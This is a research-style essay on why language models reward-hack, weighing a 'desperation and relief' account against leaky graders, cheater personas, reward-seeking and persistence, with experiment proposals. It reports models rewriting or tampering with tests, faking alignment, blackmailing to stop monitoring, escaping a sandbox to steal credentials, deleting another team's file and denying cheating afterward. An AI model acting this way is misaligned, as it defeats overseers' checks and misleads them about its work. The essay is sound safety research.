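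A commenter on nostalgebraist's essay describes what looks like such a habit. Claude Sonnet 5 spent hours failing to repair an old hard drive's boot sector, and its behaviour became increasingly extreme. The commenter suspects that many bad habits from reinforcement learning appear only when a model reaches the limit of its abilities. That would fit the toy model, but a model might also behave this way because it learned from human writing how desperate people act.

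With these numbers, one group in which hacks pass strengthens the link about as much as 3.4 groups in which the grader catches them weaken it, so the link would grow overall if hacks worked on more than about 23% of tasks. The exact threshold means little because the starting numbers are invented. But even careful developers produce many flawed tasks. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* cites the research group Epoch AI's finding that about a third of the official solutions in its own mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, contained an error. OpenAI found that 18.8% of the tasks it audited in a well-known coding benchmark had tests for features that the task description didn't mention. Both benchmarks are test sets rather than training sets, and a flawed task doesn't always reward a hack, but training tasks may well have similar problems.

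### Desperation on the way to an honest answer

In the toy model, a strict grader weakens the link between pressure and shortcuts. This conflicts with the argument in *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, by 1a3orn, that an honest success after a long struggle also reinforces the desperation that came before it. 1a3orn suggests that if the model recognises the task as artificial, internal features related to fiction or lying might also be active, so the success may reinforce those too.

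The toy model gives the opposite result because honest work and shortcuts are strict alternatives in it, so making one more likely makes the other less likely. 1a3orn's argument works only if honest work and shortcuts share some computation that training can strengthen in both.

To allow for this, we can split the choice into two steps: whether the model considers a hack, and whether it then goes ahead. If it considers a hack in half of its attempts and goes ahead in half of those, 25% of attempts end in a hack. If training raises the rate of considering a hack to 70% and lowers the rate of going ahead to 40%, the hacking rate rises to 28%, even though the grader never rewarded a hack.

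Whether training makes the model consider cutting corners more often depends on which attempts include that thought. Suppose that in the group of eight with a strict grader, the model considers cutting corners in the honest pass, both hacks and two of the five failures. The advantages of these five attempts add up to 2.65 − 4 × 0.38 = 1.13, so training makes the model consider cutting corners more often. If the honest pass didn't include the thought, the total would be −1.51 and training would make it less frequent.

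Successful attempts might well show more desperation than failed ones if success usually comes from refusing to give up. But on a task that a model solves once in 64 tries, it might succeed because it happened to see the answer early, and that attempt would then show less desperation than the others. Nobody has published a comparison of desperation in successful and failed attempts.

Turner has also corrected a claim like 1a3orn's. His 2022 essay originally said that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. He later added a note that this isn't true in general, and rewrote the essay to say that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. An update is meant to make the successful text more likely, but it might do that by strengthening a computation other than the one that produced the text.

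### Training a reward hacker on honest answers

1a3orn relies on an experiment from *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, in which Ariana Azarbal and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simple programming problems with several tests, one of which was wrong. For example, a test might expect the smallest of 10, 20 and 0 to be 20. To pass every test, the model had to special-case the wrong one by writing a function that handled it differently from other inputs. The instructions told the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, and warned that it wouldn't be rewarded otherwise. It special-cased the wrong test 28% of the time.

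The researchers generated ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones and filtered out any remaining hacks. An AI judge did most of the filtering, but Azarbal checked many answers by hand and removed two or three hacks the judge had missed. The researchers then trained GPT-4o-mini on the remaining 146 answers, without the instructions that had encouraged hacking.

On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more often than the original. When the researchers left the instructions in place during training, the model hacked less often than before.

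The likely cause is the reasoning before the answers. The model mentioned the tests in half of the examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32% and pointed out that a test was wrong in 20%. In one example, it considered adding special conditions to get around the wrong tests, then decided to write the correct function first. Most examples were less suspicious. Seven of the ten that Azarbal picked at random looked innocent.

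The researchers also trained other OpenAI models on the same answers. GPT-4o hacked more afterwards. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hacked less afterwards, but still more than if the instructions had been left in place. This suggests the effect doesn't depend entirely on a hidden quirk in GPT-4o-mini's text that only the same model would pick up.

These results fit the two-step version of the toy model. GPT-4o-mini probably learned to reason more often about passing the tests, and this outweighed what it learned from the honest endings. GPT-4.1 may already have been reasoning about the tests, so the honest endings had more effect. Training on honest attempts can therefore strengthen reasoning that also appears in hacked ones.

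Turner, who mentored the project, sees the result as a success for the idea that reward reinforces the computations leading up to it. A commenter objected that this combines two claims. The experiment shows that training can reinforce a line of written reasoning, because that reasoning was part of the text the model learned to produce, but it doesn't show that training reinforces the internal activity behind the text. 1a3orn's argument depends on the second claim, since a model can be internally desperate without showing it in its writing. Training on the answers without the reasoning would help separate the two claims, and Azarbal agreed this would be valuable.

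A more serious problem with using the experiment to support 1a3orn is that hacking increased only when the researchers removed the instructions between generating the answers and training on them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model trains on its attempts with the original context still in place, including the failed tests that made it desperate. This is closer to the version of the experiment that kept the instructions, where hacking fell. The researchers say that removing instructions is "almost certainly not" why the most advanced models hack. They are more concerned that some other training process could make models reason more about hacking. Desperation could be such a process, but the experiment didn't test it.

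Azarbal has since worked on a method that uses the same effect to improve behaviour. The model generates answers under instructions that discourage bad behaviour, then trains on those answers under more permissive instructions, so that the good behaviour carries over.

### Desperation or ordinary persistence

A commenter on 1a3orn's essay argued that trying unusual methods when stuck is sensible. If so, training that strengthens persistence is working as intended, and developers should restrict the methods instead of worrying about the desperation.

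1a3orn replied that desperation and creative thinking feel different, at least to a person. A desperate person searches nearby for any way forward, forgets the purpose and later regrets what they did. Someone thinking creatively steps back and asks whether they went wrong earlier, or whether the task makes sense. 1a3orn thinks language models often skip this step when they hack, without checking whether the task is possible, whether its author made a mistake or whether they should tell the user. Another commenter added that unusual methods are justified only when the problem is important enough, and that it is often better to stop and ask.

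The evidence from Claude doesn't clearly support 1a3orn's description. Steering Mythos Preview towards frustration made it think more before destructive actions, which is the opposite of an unreflective search. Frustration may differ from desperation, in which case the argument applies only to particular kinds of pressure.

1a3orn is more confident in an explanation for persistent hacking that doesn't involve emotion. Many training tasks have no simulated user, so a model that reports being stuck gets no reward. Even when developers do reward such reports, they may do so only on tasks where the problem is obvious early, such as a missing file. The model could then learn that reporting failure is rewarded at the start of a task but never after hours of work.

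If this is right, training would also affect how models relieve pressure. A model can end a struggle honestly by admitting failure. But if training never rewards that on long tasks and sometimes rewards a hack, the model will learn to end its struggles by hacking, whether or not it has learned to aim for relief.

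## How reward hacking spreads beyond the tasks where it was trained

If models learn to hack because hacking brings relief, the habit should appear mainly on other tasks that put them under pressure. If they learn something else, such as what kind of assistant they are, it should also appear on tasks without that pressure. Researchers have trained many models to hack and tested them on new tasks, and some of the results are relevant here, although none of the experiments was designed to test for relief.

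### From harmless tricks to serious misbehaviour

In 2024, Denison and colleagues found that models trained on mild ways of gaming a task sometimes later tampered with their own reward. A year later, in *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on example answers that gamed harmless tasks, such as writing a poem or a short program. Some of the trained models then wrote fantasies about setting up dictatorships and encouraged harmful actions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour in unrelated situations.

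In a similar experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on hacks that did only minor harm. Its hacking rate on tasks where hacking required causing significant harm then rose from 28% to 78%.

Both teams trained their models to imitate written answers. During that training, the models had no score to raise and no failed tests to get past, so it is hard to see how relief could have contributed.

Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on coding tasks with loopholes. According to Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), the models that learned to exploit the loopholes also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims.

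Jose and Stastny built an open version of this experiment. They took 103 programming problems and made the tests wrong, so a correct program would fail. The instructions included hints about the available hacks. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with GRPO. In the runs where the model learned to hack, it was hacking almost all the time by the end of training.

The researchers scored each trained model's misbehaviour from 0 to 1 by averaging ten measures. Eight came from simulated conversations. The other two came from scenarios in which the model could use blackmail to stop the company from installing a system that monitors the model's internal activity, or invent a legal violation by a colleague to expand its own role. Five hacking runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Misbehaviour rose as hacking appeared during training, but not in runs where the model never learned to hack.

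Reward hacking spreads less in some models than in others. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce Anthropic's result in other open models. The models reliably learned to hack but only sometimes became misaligned. *Investigating reward hacking*, a progress report from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, describes tests with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. After learning to hack some coding problems, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models hacked others much more readily than Qwen 3 models did.

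The most extreme case is Hacker-Opus, a model that Anthropic trained to seek reward. *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the company used large-scale reinforcement learning on many of its own training tasks that were vulnerable to hacks. Anthropic considers the result a plausible picture of what ordinary training might produce without its efforts to prevent hacking. In simulated tests, Hacker-Opus broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and gave advice on building biological weapons.

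### Five explanations

The simplest explanation is that a flawed grader rewards a hack, training strengthens the hack, and the model uses it again on tasks that look similar.

A second possibility is that the model learns a "cheater" persona. Language models can imitate many kinds of character, and training a model to cheat may make it act more generally like someone who cheats. A third possibility is reward-seeking, in which the model works out what the grader rewards and pursues that, as the late copies of o3 seemed to do.

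1a3orn favours persistence as the explanation. If training never rewards a model for reporting that it is stuck, the model learns to keep going until something passes. Under the relief explanation, hacking also lowers a pressure state, which makes the model more likely to hack again.

These explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Where hacking should spread | Effect of permitting the hack during training | Must pressure be present? |
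|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky graders | Tasks with similar loopholes | Small, because the hack still earns reward | No |
| "Cheater" persona | Anywhere a dishonest character might misbehave, even without a grader | Large, because a permitted hack isn't cheating | No |
| Reward-seeking | Tasks that the model expects a grader to score | Small, unless it changes what the model thinks graders reward | No |
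| Persistence | Long tasks where honest methods fail | Small, unless reporting failure also earns reward | The model must be stuck, but needs no pressure state |
| Relief | Tasks that raise the pressure state, even if the shortcut earns nothing | Small, unless permission lowers the pressure | Yes |

More than one of these explanations can be true. Most reward hacking probably starts with flawed graders, since training can't reward a hack that the grader catches. The other explanations are mainly about what else the model learns from hacking.

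### Giving the model permission to hack

In inoculation prompting, researchers add an instruction during training that makes the unwanted behaviour acceptable. Jose and Stastny told their model that its only goal was to pass the tests, and that hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. The model still learned to hack, but its misbehaviour score was about the same as that of models that had never learned to hack. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found the same thing, and inoculation prompting was the most reliable of the remedies they tried.

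This is probably the best evidence for distinguishing between the explanations, because the instruction changed what the hack meant without changing its score. Leaky graders explain why both models hacked, but not why only one became broadly misaligned. Relief doesn't explain that difference either if it comes from passing the tests, since both models passed them. The persona explanation predicts the result, because a model that hacks with permission isn't behaving like a cheater.

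A defender of the relief explanation could reply that permission also lowers the pressure, because a model that knows it may hack has less reason to become "desperate", so the hack would bring less relief. This objection is reasonable, and researchers could test it by comparing the "desperate" reading with and without the instruction, but neither team made that comparison.

Even if the objection is right, relief would explain only part of the misbehaviour. Steering an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with "desperate" made it blackmail more often, so pressure might contribute to the blackmail. But in the scenario with the colleague, the model stands to gain influence by lying and isn't failing at anything.

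Jose and Stastny also tried giving the model permission to hack before reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. The model then spoke well of hacking, even when challenged. But after learning to hack, it was more misaligned than the ordinary hackers, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 over four runs. Some of the increase appeared in the blackmail scenario before reinforcement learning began. What a model says about hacking therefore poorly predicts how learning to hack will change it. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing link between hacking and misalignment instead of breaking it.

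Creating a new link between hacking and another trait was more successful. About 19,000 other documents described reward hackers as preferring to judge actions by their consequences. After reading these and learning to hack, the model judged more ethical questions that way. Neither the documents nor learning to hack had this effect alone. So learning to hack seems to make the model adopt other traits it associates with hackers. Relief from internal pressure doesn't obviously explain why learning to pass broken tests should change a model's views on ethics.

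Once every attempt in a group hacks successfully, the task rewards tie and the advantages fall to nearly zero. If relief were also part of the score, as in the literal version of hidden reward, differences in relief between attempts would keep changing the model. In the runs with documents about useful hacking, misalignment stayed flat from that point to the end of training. This suggests that relief was not part of the score, but the evidence is weak because further changes might not have shown up in a measure of misalignment.

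### Habits that depend on a cue

Permission limited the wider misbehaviour in Jose and Stastny's experiment, but in *Countdown-Code* (2026) it limited the hacking itself. *Countdown-Code* gave two Qwen models arithmetic puzzles that they could solve honestly or get around by interfering with the check. During training, the prompt included a sentence that encouraged them to use the loophole, and they hacked nearly 100% of the time. When the researchers removed the sentence for testing, the hacking almost disappeared.

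If each successful hack had strengthened a general preference for relief, removing one sentence shouldn't have had such a large effect. Instead, the models learned to hack when that sentence was present. This also counts against a simple version of the leaky-grader explanation, in which a rewarded hack carries over to every task where it would work.

A learned habit that depends on a cue can be hard to detect. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 25% when the researchers told it to format its answers as Python code. In another test, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The trained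 model gave normal answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

After inoculation prompting, instructions worded like the original permission could also trigger the misalignment, even if they meant the opposite. The problem was smaller but remained when the models trained on their own answers or on examples that included reasoning, as they typically would in reinforcement learning. The persona explanation therefore has to allow for a model that acts like a cheater only in some contexts.

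A high "desperate" signal could act as a cue in the same way, as in the toy model of pressure and shortcuts, even if the shortcut brings no relief. Dubiński and colleagues tested only cues in the text, so it is unknown whether an internal state can work this way.

Inoculation prompting hasn't worked in every experiment. In the experiments by Golechha and colleagues, asking the model to hack produced the most misalignment on average. They acknowledge that the low rates of misalignment and wide margins of error make this result hard to interpret. The case against the relief explanation would be stronger if permission to hack had a consistent effect across models.

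### When honest work earns too little

In an experiment that at first seems to show the effects of pressure, *From Rebound to Remedy* gave two small models programming problems of medium and high difficulty and let them rewrite the tests. For about ten training steps, the models often rewrote the tests but still failed, because their programs couldn't pass the new versions either. They then went back to trying to solve the problems honestly, mostly without success. After about step 25, they found a way of rewriting the tests that always passed, and hacking became their main approach. Both models followed this pattern in all five repetitions.

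The relief explanation describes a model that fails repeatedly and then finds a shortcut that works. Here, though, the failures happened in separate attempts. In each attempt, the model saw only the problem and some starting code, and the tests ran after it had finished. A "desperate" signal could reflect how hard the problem looked, but the model had no record of earlier failures that would make the signal rise.

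The researchers also limited how many correct attempts could contribute to each weight update, in steps from 50 down to 10. Hacking returned sooner at lower limits. The limit only reduces how much training strengthens honest work compared with hacking. It doesn't change anything the model sees during an attempt, so it can't directly make the attempt more stressful. That favours an explanation based on ordinary task reward. On easier problems, one of the models solved enough honestly that hacking never returned.

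The team tracked three internal signals, none of which measures pressure. The signal for shortcuts followed hacking most closely. It separated hacks from other attempts with a score of 97, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, while signals for unrelated qualities such as wordiness scored between 51 and 57. The signals for deception and awareness of being evaluated were linked to hacking more weakly and less consistently. These small models may therefore represent hacking more as taking a shortcut than as fooling a grader, which is mild evidence against reward-seeking.

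Evidence from outside training supports the claim that being stuck matters. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck or when easier paths are closed. The relief and persistence explanations both predict this, but so does ordinary problem-solving, since a model has no reason to try a drastic method while a milder one still works.

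### Automated graders and bad examples

In the essay, nostalgebraist suggested that models may behave differently when they think a program is grading them. Researchers tested a related idea in Qwen3.6-27B and posted their early results on an online forum. They compared the model's activity when it was told that a script would check its answer with its activity when it was told that a person would evaluate it, then steered the model along the difference.

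Steering the model towards the grading script made it more willing to let a person die in a fictional workplace scenario and more likely to seek power in text-based games. On coding tasks where it could look up the finished fix in the project's history, it did so in 15 of 100 attempts, compared with 11 without steering and 6 when steered towards a human evaluator. The researchers argue that a pure reward-seeker has no reason to become more ruthless just because a script is checking its answer. They think the model has learned a separate persona for automated grading.

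That interpretation is uncertain. The steered model deceived and manipulated less in the games, which doesn't fit a general "cheater" persona very well. One reader proposed that automated grading makes everything seem like a game with no real consequences. Another complained that almost any result can fit the idea of separate personas, since any new finding can be taken as evidence for another split.

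The closest thing to a test of pressure in this work came from a reader, who compared the researchers' steering direction with one for anxious versus relaxed. The cosine between them was −0.006, so the two were essentially unrelated, and the effect of automated grading probably isn't anxiety. But the researchers built their direction from the model's activity before it began answering, so the comparison doesn't show what happens after an hour of failed tests.

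Cheating can also spread without training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and agents were told that work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated.

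The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those that had seen an empty record. Their weights hadn't changed, and seeing someone else's cheat isn't a failure, so neither training nor relief is needed to explain the difference. The agents may have learned how to cheat from the example, or inferred that cheating was normal in this team.

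Most agents also copied a cheat marked as rejected. An agent optimizing only for reward would have little reason to do that, so the result fits imitation better. It also means that catching a hack may not stop it from spreading once other agents have seen it.

Instructions can reduce cheating while a model is doing a task, as well as change what it learns in training. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity challenges under three sets of instructions. The first didn't mention cheating, the second forbade it, and the third added a detailed list of banned behaviour and a warning of automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% under the first set to 8.5% under the third. The challenges were just as hard each time, so difficulty alone didn't determine whether the models cheated.

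Eight models still passed at least one challenge by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more after a warning. Those four increases could be due to chance, because each model tried each challenge only once under each set of instructions, so a single extra cheat would raise its rate by more than four percentage points. The relief explanation might account for them if the threat of failure raised the pressure on those models, but Kouremetis didn't measure the models' internal states.

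None of the experiments on how hacking spreads appears to have tracked a pressure state during training. Relief may contribute when models cheat because they are stuck, and perhaps when permission makes a hack less harmful to learn, but existing results can be explained without it in both cases. Relief explains least well the misbehaviour that spreads to situations without any failure, such as framing a colleague or copying a teammate's trick.

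### How often current models hack

The report Cawley covered is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests from the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward hacking score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds results for several other models.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
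|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The newer Claude and Gemini models in this table cheated less than the older ones. The exact ranking is less certain, since the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

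The scenarios also cover more than fooling a test. In one, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams, and it deleted a large file that another team was still using. This counts as cheating because the agent crossed a boundary to reach its goal, but it may not involve any struggle. A low score on such tasks is weak evidence of what the same model does after failing for hours.

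Other tests found higher rates. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that every model it had tested on cybersecurity tasks sometimes tried to cheat. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When questioned afterwards, the models often failed to admit it.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports results from another benchmark, made of tasks that tempt models to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although Gray Swan gives both 4.1%. On one of these tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line had little effect on Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

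These tentative results, from a few days' work, suggest that some of the improvement on public tests may come from models recognising the tests. They also show that a model can largely stop cheating on a task even when the task gets no easier. If a pressure state was pushing Fable 5.2 to cheat, either the extra line lowered the pressure or the model could mostly resist it.

Better training is another likely cause of the decline. Anthropic found no single root cause when it assessed incidents in which its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. But it found that what it calls biased reasoning had become less common across its released models, and it suspects that improved training tasks are responsible. Its pre-release checks hadn't led it to expect such severe misbehaviour. It has since added a cybersecurity challenge with no permitted solution, which is closer to the situation in which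 pressure should matter.

If loopholes in the graders are the main cause, closing them should reduce hacking at every level of difficulty. If models also take shortcuts to relieve internal pressure, some shortcuts should persist on tasks that are too hard for the model, even when they earn nothing. Average hacking rates across many tasks can't distinguish between these possibilities, because a more capable model fails less often and so has fewer occasions to become desperate. It would be more useful to compare old and new models on tasks that are equally hopeless for each.

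## Experiments that could settle the question, and ways to lower pressure in training

Five proposed experiments could separate the four meanings of hidden reward. Nobody appears to have published any of them in full, although one existing study comes close to the experiment that supplies relief from another source. Some remedies for shortcuts would be useful whether or not relief acts as a reward, so developers don't need to wait for the results to use them.

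### Comparing scores when outcomes are equal

The easiest test needs no new training. Developers can store each training attempt with its score and advantage, and could add readings of the "desperate" signal. They could then compare attempts at the same task with the same true outcome, such as two list-summing tricks that both fail on other lists, and check whether the attempt in which the signal fell more also scored higher. The attempts should be about the same length, because many versions of GRPO favour short successes.

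If the grader is a program that runs tests, the answer will almost certainly be no. The experiment is more useful where another model does the grading or a critic helps calculate the advantage. In those cases, researchers could also keep the model's answer the same and rewrite only the commentary around it, once in a tense tone and once in a relieved one.

Even a small effect of relief on scores could matter on tasks the model never solves honestly, so the test needs many attempts. Suppose relief adds 0.01 to scores that otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 0.2. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 6,300 attempts with high relief and as many with low relief. This is feasible, since the coding experiment in which a model could replace its own test function produced 256 attempts at each of 200 steps, or 51,200 in one small run.

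### Training with pressure held constant

A more direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same tasks with the same grader, but hold the "desperate" signal constant in one of them. At each token, researchers would replace the part of that copy's activity along the "desperate" direction with a fixed amount. For example, if the activity were (3, 4) and the second number carried the signal, fixing the signal at 2 would change the activity to (3, 2). Training couldn't reward a drop in the signal in that copy, because the signal would never change.

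If both copies learned shortcuts equally fast, relief in this signal would be unnecessary for learning them. If the altered copy learned them more slowly, the reason would be unclear, because pressure also makes a model try more shortcuts and training can reinforce only what the model tries. A third copy, with the signal fixed at a high level, would help because it would be under pressure but never get relief. If it learned shortcuts as fast as the ordinary copy, after adjusting for how often each tried them, pressure alone would be enough to produce that learning.

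The model might also carry the same information elsewhere in its activity. When Li and colleagues removed a direction that separated good outcomes from bad ones, their untrained model reacted to good and bad news almost as it had before. A negative result would therefore be evidence only against the direction that researchers had fixed.

### Separating pay from relief

Passing the tests usually both earns the reward and lowers the pressure. To separate these effects, researchers could design tasks with four shortcuts that are equally easy to find. The grader would reward two of them. Researchers would steer the model towards "calm" after one rewarded shortcut and one unrewarded shortcut, and maintain the pressure after the other two.

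Suppose a group of eight attempts includes two with each shortcut, and relief secretly adds 0.1 to the score. GRPO would then give these advantages:

| | Shortcut lowers pressure | Shortcut leaves pressure high |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards it | +1.09 | +0.90 |
| Grader doesn't reward it | −0.90 | −1.09 |

Without the bonus, the advantages would be +1 and −1 regardless of any change in pressure. The unrewarded shortcut that brings relief becomes less common in both cases, but more slowly with the bonus. Researchers should therefore compare rates of change with and without the bonus instead of waiting for an unrewarded shortcut to spread.

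This design can't teach a model to aim at relief, because it removes the usual connection between relief and reward. To test for such an aim, researchers would first train the model on tasks where relief and reward occur together. They would then introduce the four shortcuts and see which ones the model tries before any further training.

### Supplying relief from another source

Psychologists have a standard test, called outcome devaluation, for whether an animal acts to get a particular outcome. They train the animal to perform an action for a reward, make the reward less valuable, and then see whether the animal still performs the action. *Investigating habits* describes an early version by Adams, in which animals learned to press a lever for a reward. Adams then paired the reward with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. When the animals could press the lever again but got no reward,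 those that hadn't been trained for too long pressed less. They had apparently been pressing to get the reward, since a habit would have continued.

A gentler method lets the animal eat as much of one food as it wants. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* also describes contingency degradation, in which the reward starts to arrive whether or not the animal acts. Animals then act less, which suggests they had learned what the action was for.

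*Safety signals as instrumental reinforcers during free-operant avoidance* (Fernando, Urcelay and colleagues, 2014) applied this logic to relief. Rats pressed a lever to avoid a shock, and each press turned on a five-second sound that meant they were safe. When two levers avoided the shock equally well, the rats preferred the one that made the sound, even after the shocks had stopped. The researchers played the sound to some of the rats under morphine to make it more valuable to them. Once the drug had worn off, these rats pressed more than the others if pressing produced the sound, but not if pressing was silent.

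So the sound reinforced pressing, but the rats weren't pressing in order to hear it. If they had been, they should have pressed more once the sound became more valuable, even before hearing it again. The experiments used small groups of rats, but they show that relief can strengthen a habit without becoming a goal. If a language model kept taking shortcuts after relief had lost its value, that would be evidence that it wasn't taking them to get relief, but relief could still have strengthened the shortcuts during training.

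The simplest version of this experiment for a language model would be to steer it towards "calm" after training, before it chooses what to do. A model that takes shortcuts for relief should take fewer if it is already calm. But so should a model that takes shortcuts under pressure only out of habit. Calm steering reduced cheating in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is consistent with both explanations.

A better experiment would leave the pressure before the choice unchanged and remove the relief afterwards, by holding the pressure signal high once the model has taken the shortcut. Over several tasks in the same conversation, a model that takes the shortcut for relief should try something else, while one acting from habit would keep taking it. Researchers could also lower the signal at random moments, regardless of what the model does, as in contingency degradation.

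Animal research suggests two precautions. The first is to let the model experience the change before testing it. Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, describe young rats that didn't look for food when hungry unless they had eaten while hungry before. The second is to check that the outcome has lost its value. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that weak devaluation can make purposeful actions look like habits. For instance, if a model's "desperate" signal still fell a little after the shortcut, continued cheating wouldn't show that the shortcut had become a habit.

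### Withdrawing the reward

The last experiment would train a model to use two shortcuts equally often, one that lowers pressure and one that doesn't, and then switch to a grader that catches both. If relief is part of the score, the shortcut that lowers pressure should fade more slowly.

The model must be able to solve some of the tasks honestly. Otherwise every attempt scores zero, and training won't favor anything else over the shortcut. The model also shouldn't hack on nearly every attempt at the start. If it hacks on 99% of attempts, about 92% of groups of eight attempts will contain only hacks.

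A sharper version of the experiment would train only on impossible tasks, with a grader strict enough that every attempt scores zero. Researchers would also have to turn off any rewards for length or format. Ordinary training would then leave the use of shortcuts roughly unchanged. If a shortcut that relieved pressure steadily became more common while one that didn't stayed level, the task reward couldn't be the cause. This is probably the best single test of whether relief affects the training updates.

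### What each account predicts

The table shows what each meaning of hidden reward predicts on its own. More than one could be true of the same model.

| Test | Relief is in the score or update | The model aims at relief | Training strengthens habits that occur under pressure | Relief guides choices within one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare equal outcomes | More relief, higher score or advantage | No difference | No difference | No difference |
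| Hold pressure constant in training | Shortcuts spread more slowly, even if pressure stays high | No aim of relief develops | Shortcuts still spread if pressure stays high | The model drops shortcuts more often if pressure stays high |
| Separate pay from relief | Relief helps both rewarded and unrewarded shortcuts | The model tries shortcuts that bring relief first | Only pay matters | The model sticks with shortcuts that bring relief, but only rewarded ones spread |
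| Remove relief after the shortcut | No clear prediction, since a habit may remain | The model tries something else on later tasks | The habit continues | The model resumes searching in the same attempt |
| Stop paying on impossible tasks | Shortcuts that bring relief spread | Little change | Little change | Little change |

### Ways the results could mislead

Training can change what a probe measures. In the experiment with the replaceable test function, a probe separated hacks from other answers almost perfectly before training but classified only about 80% of attempts correctly during it. If a "desperate" reading changed over a training run, the pressure might have changed or the probe might have become less accurate. Researchers should rebuild the emotion vector at several stages of training and repeat checks such as the one with rising doses of Tylenol.

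Steering can also damage a model's abilities. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that an agent may fail consistently because it lacks ability, even if it has the goal. Similarly, a model whose "desperate" signal is held constant might stop hacking because it can no longer find a hack. Researchers could check for this by asking the model to hack with the signal still held constant, and by testing it on ordinary problems. They should also repeat the experiment with random directions of the same strength.

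The hardest problem is that pressure rises on difficult tasks, where models also have ordinary reasons to hack. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), for example, a small Llama model wrote short texts under rules such as "no commas", and the score included a secret bonus for using the word "silver". When the model had to satisfy every rule to earn the visible part of the reward, which it almost never managed, it took 38 training steps for half of its answers to contain "silver". It took 77 steps when the model earned partial credit for seven of the rules and could gradually improve.

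Prime Intellect used identical prompts in these comparisons, and the model didn't see its score while writing, so pressure during an attempt is unlikely to explain the difference. When the visible reward hardly varied, training mainly had the behavior that earned the bonus left to strengthen. An experiment on relief must change the pressure while keeping the task and grading the same, because comparing hard tasks with easy ones would mix the effect of pressure with the effect of how much the visible reward varies.

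Researchers who study functional welfare have proposed two requirements for experiments that try to improve a model's state, and both apply to these tests. Several signs of the state should improve together, and the model should still detect when it is failing. Steering that makes the model write more cheerfully but leaves its confidence and backtracking unchanged may not have relieved any pressure. If steering makes a failing model register success, it may take fewer shortcuts only because it has stopped looking for a solution. The three tests that Jhaveri and colleagues proposed for welfare measures would be a useful first check on the pressure signal.

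### Fixing tasks and rewarding honest failure

The safest use of pressure signals is probably to find bad training tasks. During the later training of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic regularly sampled transcripts and measured internal features for concepts including distress, deception and reward hacking. It flagged a transcript if a feature's peak was in the top 1% of a reference set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed those where, for example, the model was only reading about the concept. Staff reviewed the most worrying groups by hand.

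In one case, the task required the model to delete files, but a bug left it without a tool to do so. The model emptied the files instead, and a feature for guilt and shame was active as it considered this. The solution was valid, so checking only the result might have missed the problem. Anthropic worried that rewarding such attempts could teach the model to ignore restrictions more generally.

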